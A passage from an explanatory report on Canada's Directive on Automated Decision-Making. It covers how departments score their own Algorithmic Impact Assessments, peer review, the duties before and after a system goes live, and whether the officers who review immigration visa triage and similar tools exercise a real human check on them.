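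Other parts of the later assessment suggest that nobody checked it closely. The department answered "yes" when asked whether the system connects to other IT systems, and "yes" again when asked whether it uses information in a closed system with no connections to any other. The first answer added four risk points and the second earned a mitigation point. They can hardly both be right, unless the department understood "connection" in two different ways. When asked why the impacts were reversible and brief, the department pasted a general paragraph about reducing the backlog, which it also used to justify its ratings for rights and dignity.

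### Departments score themselves

Nobody outside the department has to confirm the answers before the tool assigns a level, but TBS tells departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request. A TBS team can help with the answers, though Deshaies told Kaye that departments do not have to work with it. He acknowledged that the quality of assessments varied, but thought it had improved over five years. IT staff often completed the early assessments, and Deshaies suggested that technical experts might lack the background in law, human rights and social effects that the questions require.

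Even a careful team has to decide what a question in the assessment refers to. IRCC, the federal immigration department, has tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high. It then chose "little to no impact" for rights, dignity, health and economic interests, reasoning that the tools only sort files and help approve them.

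Both answers make sense, because a work permit decision matters greatly to the applicant, while the tools' contribution to it may not. IRCC again considered the decision itself when assessing reversibility, noting that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to court, but it added that the tools don't refuse anyone. The form's phrase "impacts resulting from the decision" allows either reading, so two departments could score similar tools quite differently.

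The tools had a raw score of 52 out of 126, or 41%, which placed them at Level II. A stricter assessment might have reached the same level, since rating the effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "high" would have added about eight points and raised the score to 48%, still just within Level II.

Uncertainty also tends to lower the score, because TBS tells teams that do not know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For the risk questions, however, it can understate the risk. A team that does not know whether a harm would be permanent, for example, would choose "reversible". Across the seven four-step scales on the earlier form, not knowing the answers could have lowered the score by as much as 21 points. Telling teams to select the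 highest score for unknown risks would have given them a reason to find out the answers.

The 2025 form partly addresses this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer to whether the training data is biased or unrepresentative. A team that chooses it must explain why. The questions on reversibility and duration don't have this option.

Departments can also see how each answer affects the result, because the weights are in the public code. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for version 0.10.0 invited users to run the tool as many times as they needed, and the tool stored answers only on the user's computer. A team could therefore try different answers until the level dropped and leave no public trace of its earlier attempts. These assessments contain no evidence that any team did so. Repeated runs also let a team find out which design choices raise the risk.

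Outside review can partly remedy scoring mistakes, but whether a department needs a review depends on the score. Under version 0.10.0, Level I systems needed no peer review, so a department that wrongly scored its system at Level I would have avoided the review most likely to catch the mistake.

*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society that drew on impact assessments in fields such as the environment and privacy, had already warned against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics", because people might then have no good way to measure or contest the harm done to them. The current form partly addresses this by asking whether the department consulted the clients the system would affect most and those it would harm. But the answers count as mitigation, and a department can answer no and explain why.

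*L'évaluation d'impact algorithmique* (Lehagre, 2021), a study for Etalab, the French government's office for open data, examined Canada's AIA alongside other algorithmic impact assessment tools. Etalab chose the tools because they were widely known and often the first of their kind. The study's subtitle describes algorithmic impact assessment as a tool that has yet to prove itself. That was fair in 2021, when the method had very little track record, and there is still little evidence on whether Canada's scores are reliable.

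### Credit for mitigation

The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards and reflects the common-sense view that managing a risk well reduces it, but it has two weaknesses.

The mitigation questions give credit for some things the directive already requires at every level, including monitoring outcomes and offering clients a way to challenge decisions. A team that completes the form at the design stage can also earn points for plans, because many of the questions at that stage take the form "Will you...?" The second assessment, just before launch, should replace those plans with facts.

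The other weakness is that most of the measures don't make a decision easier to undo. Consulting more people, keeping a log of software changes and removing names from the data are useful. Together with other measures, they could help move a system from Level III to Level II, where the rules on peer review and human involvement are looser. But they wouldn't help a client who lost a home because of a wrong decision get it back. A recourse process, which is one of the 41 items, could help if it works before the harm becomes permanent.

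TBS writes that carrying out the safeguards required for a level "does not alter the impact level" of a project. This is true of a completed assessment, but the level can fall if a department completes a new one and the added safeguards raise the project's mitigation score above the threshold.

So far the deduction seems to have made little difference in the cases for which figures are available. IRCC's work permit tools scored 35 out of 46 on mitigation, two points short of the threshold, and would have been at Level II either way. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69 for IRCC's newer model for study permit extensions. That mitigation score is well above the 80% threshold, so the deduction lowers the result from 34% to 29%, but both figures are in Level II.

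### The case for a scored questionnaire

Every department has to answer the same AIA questions, on topics such as personal data, secrecy and reversibility. An official who wants a low impact level has to commit to specific answers in public, and critics can dispute them one at a time. The flaws in the Employment Insurance assessment are visible only because the department published every answer with its points. The main alternative is to let each department write its own account of the risks and choose its own safeguards. Such accounts can go deeper than a form, but they are hard to compare and easy to write selectively.

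Immigration lawyers have found the published assessments useful. William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the AIA process, told Kaye about an assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work programme. IRCC had published it with an analysis of the tool's effects on different groups of people. Tao and his colleagues learned from the document that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. They had previously asked for such analyses with little success. The assessments are the main public source of information about many of the systems that affect Tao's clients.

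The page for version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire listed a completion time of 35 minutes or more, although gathering the facts and consulting lawyers and privacy staff would take much longer. A quick first attempt makes sense at the start of a project, when a team can still choose a simpler model, use less personal data or leave the final decision to an officer. If the result is Level III, the team also learns early that it will have to plan for stricter safeguards.

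Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which handles pay for many federal employees, used the form in this way for an AI assistant meant to help staff clear a backlog of pay cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* date from the design phase, when the team was running the prototype on synthetic data, so no employee's pay was at risk yet.

The federal police assessed Griffeye, a tool that helps investigators sort images and videos of child sexual exploitation, at a much later stage. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe the software as "already in Use". The published answers still gave the public some information about the tool, but the score came too late to influence the choice of software or how the force first used it.

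## What must be done before a system goes live?

Compliance work starts before a department has chosen any software. According to TBS, the department gets legal advice at the concept stage, completes a first AIA at the start of design, and completes a second once the system is built. Testing, peer review and the other safeguards come between the two assessments. The department then publishes the results and obtains any approval the system's impact level requires.

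The table lists the steps roughly in order. Guidance issued since June 2025 confirms only some of them, so the last column shows which version of the rules each row comes from.

| Step | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current guidance |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current guidance |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2023 text; same levels in 2024 draft |
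| Peer review | No | One expert | One expert | Two experts | Current guidance |
| Training | No | Documentation only | Courses | Recurring courses and proof of completion | 2023 text |
| Continuity plan for outages | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2023 text |
| Published AIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current guidance |
| Approval to operate | No | No | Deputy head | Treasury Board | 2023 text |

The November 2024 draft would have extended training and approval to Levels I and II.

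A department must meet only some of these duties before it may use a system. TBS's 2023 text required departments to release the AIA, set up testing, publish the peer review and obtain approval before launch. They had to carry out Gender-based Analysis Plus during development. The text set no deadline for training, so a department could have launched a system first and trained the officers who used it afterwards without breaking the letter of the rule.

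### Legal advice and the first assessment

Early legal advice matters most when a department buys software. A supplier may treat its model as a trade secret, and TBS advises departments to ask their lawyers whether the licence would limit their ability to access and test the product. A department that asks after signing the contract may be unable to run the tests the directive requires.

Privacy staff also need to be involved early to check that the programme is allowed to collect the personal information and needs it. TBS's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) adds data ethics and equity teams to the list of people to consult before adopting AI. It also advises departments with poor data to use less demanding tools until their data improves.

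The first AIA gives the team a provisional impact level. The Government of Canada's spring 2025 questions also cover the programme's current performance, its targets, the change the team expects from automation, and whether the team considered a process without automation. Careful answers give the department a baseline for judging the finished system.

### What the department tests

The testing duty has grown. TBS's 2021 text required tests for bias in the data but not in the model. The 2023 text added the model, since a model can treat groups differently even when nobody has found a fault in its data. It also required departments to check that their data was relevant, accurate and up to date. In November 2024, TBS proposed adding tests for accuracy and for anything that might infringe human rights. Mabkhout's account of the 2025 text confirms that the human rights test was added.

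The current form shows what a thorough test would include. In it, the Government of Canada asks whether the department has assessed the system's performance for clients of different genders, ages, races, languages and ethnicities, including people who belong to several of these groups. A separate question covers clients with different disabilities. If the department finds a difference in performance, it must state whether the difference is justified and whether it has dealt with the consequences.

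Suppose the benefit-sorting software handles 9,000 applications in English and 1,000 in French, and wrongly sends 3% of the English applications and 12% of the French ones to the slow queue. That is 270 errors in English and 120 in French, or 3.9% overall. A department that measures only overall accuracy can report 96.1%, but it would have to test by language to see that French-speaking applicants are four times as likely to suffer an error.

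### Who sets the pass mark

The department decides whether to set a passing standard for its tests and what that standard is. Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft sets a maximum error rate, a required measure of fairness or a minimum sample size. The department must develop "processes" for testing and is asked on the form to describe the metrics it used. The directive therefore provides no standard for deciding whether, for example, the Employment Insurance model's 90% rate for identifying unchanged claims is good enough.

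A single pass mark for all government systems would make little sense. A 10% error rate may be tolerable in software that sorts files for further review but indefensible in software that helps decide whether to remove someone from Canada. Measures of fairness can also conflict, because reducing one kind of error for a group may increase another.

These are good reasons for letting the pass mark vary between systems, but they don't justify letting a department choose it after seeing the results. A team under pressure to clear a backlog could decide that whatever rate its model achieved was acceptable. TBS could prevent this with fairly little effort by requiring departments to state their thresholds in the first AIA and report the results against them in the second.

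A failed test does not automatically stop a launch either. On the current form, a department can answer that a difference in performance is not justified, describe its response and go on to the next question. The failure stops the project only if someone acts on it. Lawyers might warn that the system would breach human rights law, a peer reviewer might call for major changes, or the official responsible might refuse to proceed. At Level I, where the directive requires no peer review, the decision rests largely with the team and its managers.

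### Gender-based Analysis Plus

Gender-based Analysis Plus considers sex and gender along with factors such as age, disability, education, income, language, race and religion, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group.

Bias testing examines what the software does, while this analysis also covers how that affects people. The sorting software might make equally few mistakes for every group and still do unequal harm, because a delay is far more serious for some applicants than for others.

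Under TBS's 2024 draft, the department's analysis at Levels II to IV must assess the likely effects of the system, its data and the final decision on different population groups, citing data where possible. If the data does not exist, the department must identify the gap. It must also describe its measures for dealing with the risks it has found.

Neither the 2023 text nor the draft requires the department to publish the analysis. A department can answer "no" to the current form's questions about whether it has analysed its data in this way and whether the findings are public. William Tao could read the analysis he found so informative about an immigration tool because IRCC chose to release it with the assessment.

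### Training and contingency plans

Under the 2023 text, training requirements began at Level II with documentation on the system's design and functions. At Level III, staff had to complete courses. At Level IV, the courses had to be recurring, and the department needed a way to verify that staff had completed them. Consistent with these rules, Public Services and Procurement Canada's published assessment of a Level II system lists only documentation as a training requirement, and a published Government of Canada assessment of a Level I system lists none.

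This left a gap at the lower levels, where officers may use a system's output every day without being taught when to distrust it. TBS therefore proposed role-specific training at every level for each employee who develops, uses or manages a system, or makes decisions relating to it. At Levels III and IV, the training would recur and include the technical side of the system. But the draft dropped the Level IV requirement to verify that staff had completed the training. The current form includes a question specifically about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

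The 2023 text also required a plan for outages at Levels III and IV. The 2024 draft removed this clause, but the Treasury Board may have kept it. TBS's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which uses the 2025 numbering, still lists contingency plans for those two levels among the documents a reviewer should receive.

### Peer review

Peer review, which applies from Level II upwards, is the only step in which the directive requires someone from outside the project to examine the system in detail. According to TBS, departments must consult at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. The two experts at Level IV must produce independent reports. The first edition of TBS's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, before the current directive, gave the same numbers.

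That was almost five years after departments had to start complying with the directive. The guide draws on a 2020 report by Kelly Bronson, Jason Millar and their team at the University of Ottawa, who examined how peer review should work under the directive.

#### Who the reviewers are

A reviewer can come from a federal, provincial or municipal institution, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company. A department can also ask for a review by an advisory board that TBS specifies. The 2023 text was stricter at Level IV, where it required federal experts to come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

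TBS expects reviewers to have at least five years of relevant work experience, though the department may accept a mix of education and experience. The review needs both technical knowledge, such as statistics or machine learning, and knowledge of a field such as ethics, privacy or public policy. Few people are expert in both, so TBS strongly recommends several reviewers at every level, but a department can meet the minimum at Level III with one.

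The 2023 text allowed a department to publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of commissioning a review. Referees might judge whether a method is sound and original, but they would have little reason to check whether benefit applicants can appeal. The 2024 draft removed the journal option, and the current guide does not mention it.

#### What they examine

The reviewer first checks the AIA answers against the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If the reviewer finds discrepancies that call for a new AIA, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them. This check is the best protection against the scoring mistakes described in the previous section, at least for systems that score high enough to need a review.

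The reviewer then looks at the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security, the division of responsibility and the system's readiness for real use. The documents TBS suggests include the source code, performance figures, the other models the team considered and evidence of bias testing. For outside software, the reviewer should also confirm that the department has a report from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security on supply chain risks.

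But this is mainly a review of documents. TBS tells reviewers to assess the material "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and says they should have access to the model "where possible". A reviewer might therefore approve a department's test results without rerunning any tests, and could miss a mistake in the testing code, especially if they saw only a summary of the results.

TBS suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should start early enough for the team to fix problems, but late enough for the reviewer to judge the actual system. The final report must identify the reviewers and the version of the model, state whether the impact level is right, and separate major issues from minor ones. A major issue casts doubt on the validity or quality of the project and often requires substantial changes before launch.

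#### How independent they are

The department finds and chooses the reviewers, writes the statement of work and provides any payment. TBS lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, along with involvement in the project and personal or professional ties to the department. Reviewers must disclose such conflicts, and the department decides whether it can manage them. If it cannot, it should not enter into an agreement with the reviewer.

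TBS also recommends choosing experts from outside the department, paying the reviewer's institution instead of the individual where possible, and being careful when two departments review each other's work. These precautions are sensible, but most are not mandatory. A reviewer who hopes for more government work has a reason to be lenient, and a department that wants an easy review can look for a reviewer known for leniency. Companies also pay their own auditors, but a professional body licenses those auditors and can discipline them. The guide provides for no similar oversight of reviewers.

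If TBS assigned the reviewers, their income would depend less on the department's choice. The advisory board option comes close to this, but departments do not have to use it. The present arrangement does have a practical advantage, since the department knows which skills its system needs and which experts already have the necessary security clearance.

#### Whether the department must act

The department can reject the reviewer's recommendations. Its response lists the changes it will make or explains why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the response before launch.

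The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. It can publish only a summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, and it must justify doing so. The department writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. TBS encourages the department to publish its response to the review but doesn't require it. The public could therefore learn that a reviewer found a major problem without learning whether the department fixed it.

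Publishing peer reviews puts some pressure on officials to follow them, but reviewers cannot block a launch. An official who launches a system against a reviewer's published advice will find the decision hard to defend if the predicted harm occurs. The pressure is weaker when the public sees only a summary or when few people read the review.

### The second assessment and publication

Projects often change between the first AIA and the second. A team that planned to use one database may have added two more, or a tool meant to help officers may now decide some cases without them. The new answers can raise the impact level, which brings stricter requirements. A project that moves from Level III to Level IV needs a second expert and, under the 2023 text, approval from the Treasury Board instead of the deputy head.

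It makes sense to draft the second AIA before the peer review ends, so the reviewer can check it and the department can correct it. TBS also tells departments to have privacy officials review the document before publication. The department then publishes the final version on the Open Government Portal in English and French.

The 2024 draft would also have required the responsible official to approve a summary, before launch, of how the system's use was fair, effective, transparent and in line with the directive, and to send it to TBS. Departments would not have had to wait for TBS to agree. The only reporting clause in the 2023 text was 6.5.1, but current guidance also refers to 6.5.2, the number of the summary requirement in the draft. The Treasury Board therefore probably adopted some form of the requirement, though its wording may have changed.

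### Who approves the launch

In both the 2023 text and the 2024 draft, the deputy head approves Level III systems and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, approves Level IV systems. A Level III decision is therefore made above the programme that would use the software but within the department. Neither version sets criteria for granting or refusing approval.

The approval requirement for Level II systems has changed over time, and official documents disagree about it. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early checklist still marked as a draft, names the Enterprise Architecture Review Board as the approver. The 2023 text required no approval at Level I or II, so Public Services and Procurement Canada's Level II assessment lists "None". In November 2024, TBS proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme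 approve systems at both levels.

Guidance issued under the 2025 text supports part of that proposal. Departments must now approve the AIA as well as complete it, and the assistant deputy minister must consider the peer review before a Level II system starts. Neither requirement proves that a Level II system needs a separate approval to operate, so the safest reading is that a senior official must approve the assessment at Level II, while the separate approval remains a proposal from 2024.

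Even if the proposal is now in force, it adds accountability more than independence, because the official who decides whether the system is ready would also run the programme and answer for its backlog. A named approver is still better than none, because that person cannot later claim that the technicians launched the system without permission.

### Duties after launch

A system that passes every test before launch can still get worse later if applicants' circumstances change, a new law alters who qualifies, or another department reformats the data it supplies. The directive therefore requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule for systems at every impact level. Under the 2023 text, monitoring had to guard against unintended outcomes and check that the system still complied with the law and the directive. The current version also covers human rights.

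Departments must update the AIA when a system changes, and must also review and approve the AIA on a schedule. TBS sets no fixed interval but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many clients, operate in fast-changing conditions or sit at Level III or IV. The 2023 text also required departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system met the programme's objectives.

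The most useful addition in TBS's 2024 draft would require departments to record client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides (cases where a person rejects the system's output), and to use these records to find and correct problems. It is unclear whether this duty is in force. The peer review clause moved from 6.3.5 in the 2023 text to 6.3.7 in the current one, so the Treasury Board added clauses before it. The new duty could be one of them, but the renumbering does not confirm this. The current form includes a question about whether the department has a process for logging overrides.

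Such records would catch problems that testing missed. If officers usually reject 2% of the software's recommendations and the figure rises to 10% in a month, the applications, the data or the model has probably changed. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the software is accurate or that officers have stopped checking it. A low number of complaints is also hard to interpret, because applicants may not know that software sorted their files, and people who receive money by mistake seldom report it. Departments therefore also need to check a random sample of cases, as the Employment Insurance team planned to do.

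Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft specifies when a department must switch off a system that is causing harm. The draft refers only to "corrective actions", which could mean anything from a software fix to a full suspension. As with the tests before launch, the department decides how bad the results must be before it switches the system off.

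## When must a human make the final decision, and how real is that check?

The directive allows a Level I or II system to decide a case without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the department must define what people do during the process, and a person must make the final decision. Level III starts at a score of about 50%. Below that score, the directive would let software refuse an applicant without any officer looking at the file, although the programme's own statute might still require an officer to review it. Some irreversible decisions could also fall below that score, because reversibility adds so few points.

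The 2023 text said little about what the people involved had to do. In November 2024, TBS proposed more detail:

| Levels | 2023 text | November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | The system may still decide alone, but people take part in quality assurance and can override it. |
| III and IV | The process has specific points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision. | The process has clearly defined human involvement, and a human makes the final decision. People review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it. |

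Official guidance does not make clear how much of the proposal is in the 2025 text. TBS's current AIA page confirms only that human involvement increases with the impact level. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of Canada's visa system, lists human override among the mandatory measures at Level II. This fits the proposal, but the study's list also includes quarterly reviews, which appear in neither version. The division between Levels II and III is the same in both versions, but the duties to review and override are best treated as proposals.

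Under the 2023 text, an officer who clicked "accept" on every recommendation would still have made the final decision. The proposed duty to review for accuracy and appropriateness would require that officer to check the facts and consider whether the result suits the person, but the proposal does not specify how long a review should take or what the officer must read. At Levels I and II, the power to override helps only if someone looks at the case, which may not happen until the client complains or a spot check selects the file.

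### How visa triage works

The best-documented example is the immigration department, IRCC. Its automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of temporary residence applications a year before an officer opens them, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. IRCC began in 2018 with models for online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022, it updated both and added a third model for all other countries. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, says all three work the same way.

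Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, described the first stages in a brief to Parliament, and IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* covers the later ones:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications and remove them from the automated stream.
2. The model sorts the remaining applications into tiers of low, medium and high complexity.
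3. The system approves the eligibility of routine applicants, such as some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past 10 years.
4. An officer checks whether each of these applicants is admissible, which includes security and criminal checks. The officer can overturn the eligibility approval and makes the final decision.
5. For all other applications, an officer assesses eligibility as well as admissibility.

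The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, but the eligibility assessment it automates involves a good deal of judgment. It includes whether a visitor is likely to leave Canada at the end of the stay, which an officer would otherwise judge from evidence such as the applicant's job, savings and family ties.

The model is a decision tree, which runs each application through if-then rules that a person can read. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed it in 2018. Das and colleagues report that the reviewers praised the method's transparency and endorsed retraining the model every three months. The reviewers also recommended trying more complex models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Refusals were a fairly small share of the past cases, so the team left out some of the other cases to help the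 model learn from the refusals, a technique called under-sampling.

The review predates the directive, and the Government of Canada acknowledges in its record for the visa assessment that the review does not cover all of the directive's considerations. The review also cannot have tested the worldwide model, which IRCC introduced four years later.

IRCC rated the visa system at Level II, the same as its work permit tools, though Das and colleagues do not give the score. In both assessments, IRCC rated the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", for much the same reasons.

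Few performance figures are public. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the system made eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. To check that the system is working properly, IRCC has officers fully review a percentage of the applications the system would approve. The briefing gives neither that percentage nor the rate at which officers disagreed with the system.

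Even a high rate of agreement between officers and the model would not reveal a bias they share. The model is trained on officers' past decisions, which Bellissimo Law Group warned might reflect racism and other bias. If officers have been too suspicious of applicants from one country, the model may reproduce that bias and agree with them. Detecting this error requires a comparison with something other than officers' usual practice, such as how often visitors from each country overstayed.

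### What the officer sees

IRCC withholds all information about the visa model's analysis from officers, who also do not know the rules behind its sorting or automatic approvals, according to the assessment that Das and colleagues examined. This should make it harder for the model to sway them.

Officers can still infer from a missing eligibility approval that the system did not classify the file as routine. IRCC evidently recognises that this could sway them, because it teaches them that a missing approval is no reason to refuse. It also has a tool for visitor records, which let people extend a visit, and it expects officers to approve most of the applications that the tool does not. So officers do not treat a missing approval as a refusal, but it could still make them somewhat more suspicious.

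*Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a post on the lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, raised this concern and published approval rates for each tier up to January 2020. These rates cannot show whether the tiers influenced officers. A model that works well puts the strongest applications in the lowest tier, so approval rates would differ even if officers knew nothing about the tiers. A better test would give similar officers the same files but show the tier to only half of the officers.

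The tools for in-Canada work permits give officers more information. IRCC provides a spreadsheet with the sorting result for each application and key details from the file. The department's user manual describes the groups as administrative and warns that they give no guidance on a client's risk. Officers are trained not to let the result influence them, and staff monitor whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the tools. But the assessment does not report how often officers and the tools agree, so readers cannot tell whether the training works.

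Showing officers the result may anchor their judgment, while hiding the reasoning makes a faulty rule harder to notice. A visa officer who doubts an automatic approval cannot see what it was based on and may have to reassess eligibility from the beginning. IRCC relies instead on lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts to review the rules before it uses them. Their review can catch a bad rule before it affects thousands of people, but it cannot catch the wrong answers that a reasonable rule gives in unusual cases.

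### Where IRCC keeps an officer by choice

IRCC had published seven AIAs by December 2023, all of which rated their systems at Level II, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. The directive therefore did not require a human to make the final decision in any of those programmes. Immigration law also generally allows automated systems to make decisions, under section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. The officer's role in visitor visas is largely IRCC's own policy, which the department could change.

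It has already gone further in two programmes. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the systems and the parts of each application that they approve:

| Programme | What the system can approve | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | Eligibility of routine applicants | Officer |
| Visitor records | Eligibility of routine applicants | Officer |
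| Spouses and partners, in Canada and abroad | Eligibility of routine sponsors and applicants | Officer |
| In-Canada work permits and International Experience Canada, a youth programme | Eligibility of routine applicants | Officer |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part of routine applications | Officer, who also assesses the refugee |
| Electronic travel authorisations | The whole application, in some cases | System for some approvals, officer for all refusals |
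| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary measure) | The whole application, in some cases | System for some approvals, officer for all refusals |

The travel authorisation system predates the AIA requirement. The Ukraine system has an assessment, which put it at Level II. According to its public record, officers may still approve applications that a rule removes from the automated process. The Government of Canada released the AIA for IRCC's study permit extension model in November 2025.

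IRCC's claims about human control need careful reading because an officer makes every decision to refuse, but an automated system can grant some permissions to travel or work without an officer. There is a good case for treating refusals and approvals differently. A wrongful refusal can separate a family or make someone lose a job, while a wrongful approval usually benefits the applicant, and border officers may have another chance to catch it.

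Sorting can still put applicants at a disadvantage, because those outside the routine group wait for a full review and face more scrutiny. In Britain, the Home Office defended its visa streaming tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". *When is a decision automated* recounts that the Home Office promised to review the tool and stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge. The withdrawal does not prove that the tool was unlawful, but a department cannot assume that sorting is harmless just because officers make the decisions.

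The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, comes closer than any other Canadian system to working against applicants. It uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse a programme, for example with forged documents. IRCC uses these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. It does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide those applications, so that they do not refuse someone merely because software flagged the file. This safeguard depends on those officers being unable to tell why a file was sent for verification.

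In a 2022 briefing, IRCC denied reports that it was automating pre-removal risk assessments, which consider the danger a person would face if Canada removed them.

The department's position on generative AI is less clear. The February 2026 note rules out using tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. But it also lists creating summaries among IRCC's uses of generative AI, without specifying what staff summarise. If the summaries covered clients' files and officers used them to decide eligibility, TBS would count that as partial automation.

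### Chinook

In public debate, people often confuse visa triage with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that IRCC has used since 2018. Visa triage sorts applications and approves some people's eligibility. Chinook displays information from the files in a simpler form so that an officer can work through many applications quickly.

IRCC says that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. It says that it built the tool in Microsoft Excel without AI or advanced analytics, and that an officer reads the information and decides. None of the evidence here contradicts this description.

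Critics are more concerned about how officers use the tool. Das and colleagues report that immigration lawyers and advocates described officers relying on condensed information instead of the full application, and standard refusal templates that produced generic reasons. A tool with no decision rules can still affect the outcome if the officer never opens a letter that answers the main objection to the application.

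IRCC's reasons also do not settle whether the directive covers Chinook. The directive applies to software without AI, and TBS's examples of covered uses include presenting an officer with information from multiple sources. The stronger argument for excluding Chinook is that it predates April 2020, but this holds only if IRCC has not significantly modified it since.

In its list of technology, IRCC says that a tool needs an AIA only if it makes or recommends a decision, which is a narrower view than TBS's. Yet IRCC also lists an AIA as "in progress" for an unnamed processing aid, almost certainly Chinook, that gathers application information into one spreadsheet. IRCC may be assessing the tool voluntarily, or it may have concluded that later changes brought the tool within the directive.

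### Do people correct automated advice?

The rule for Levels III and IV depends on a person noticing at least some of the machine's mistakes. Automation bias would make that less likely, but the evidence for this bias is mixed.

In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong but came with a simple, readable explanation, they chose less accurately than when they worked alone. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of a European report, uses the study to show that explanations can encourage people to rely too heavily on a system. The finding matters for the directive because it treats explanation as a safeguard, but choosing a drug is a different task from judging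 a benefit claim.

Experiments on government decisions are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. Participants received the same advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any study. In the second study, however, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its label. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit decisions had made them more careful.

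These results show that the "algorithm" label did not make people defer more, but they don't establish that people catch errors, since someone can defer too much to both software and human experts.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines errors in a risk-scoring system in real use. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the scores to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

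That helps explain the difference from the antidepressant study. People seem better at correcting a machine when they have good information that it lacked or misread. An officer who sees only a score, or a summary drawn from the same data, has much less chance of catching its mistakes.

Working conditions also matter. In another example that Simmons & Simmons summarise, advisers were supposed to be able to intervene in a system's decisions, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often kept them from doing so effectively. An experiment that gives participants plenty of time and no backlog may therefore overestimate how well officers would do at work.

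None of these studies involved Canadian officers, but they support the conclusion that a human check can work if the person has independent information, time and freedom to disagree. The directive's requirement that a human make the final decision does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### How to tell whether a check is real

European regulators have gone further than TBS in describing a real check. Their guidance does not bind Canadian departments, but it suggests what to look for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects several assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. A department therefore has to establish that its operators have both.

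#### Access to the full file

*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a recruiter using software that ranks candidates. The recruiter reads the candidates' answers as well as their scores and can consult other material such as CVs. The Dutch regulator similarly expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

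IRCC says its work permit officers look beyond the spreadsheet to the application and supporting documents. Computer logs of which documents an officer opened before deciding could be used to check this. If officers refused many applicants without opening the evidence on the disputed point, they would have access to the full file but not be using it.

#### Authority to disagree

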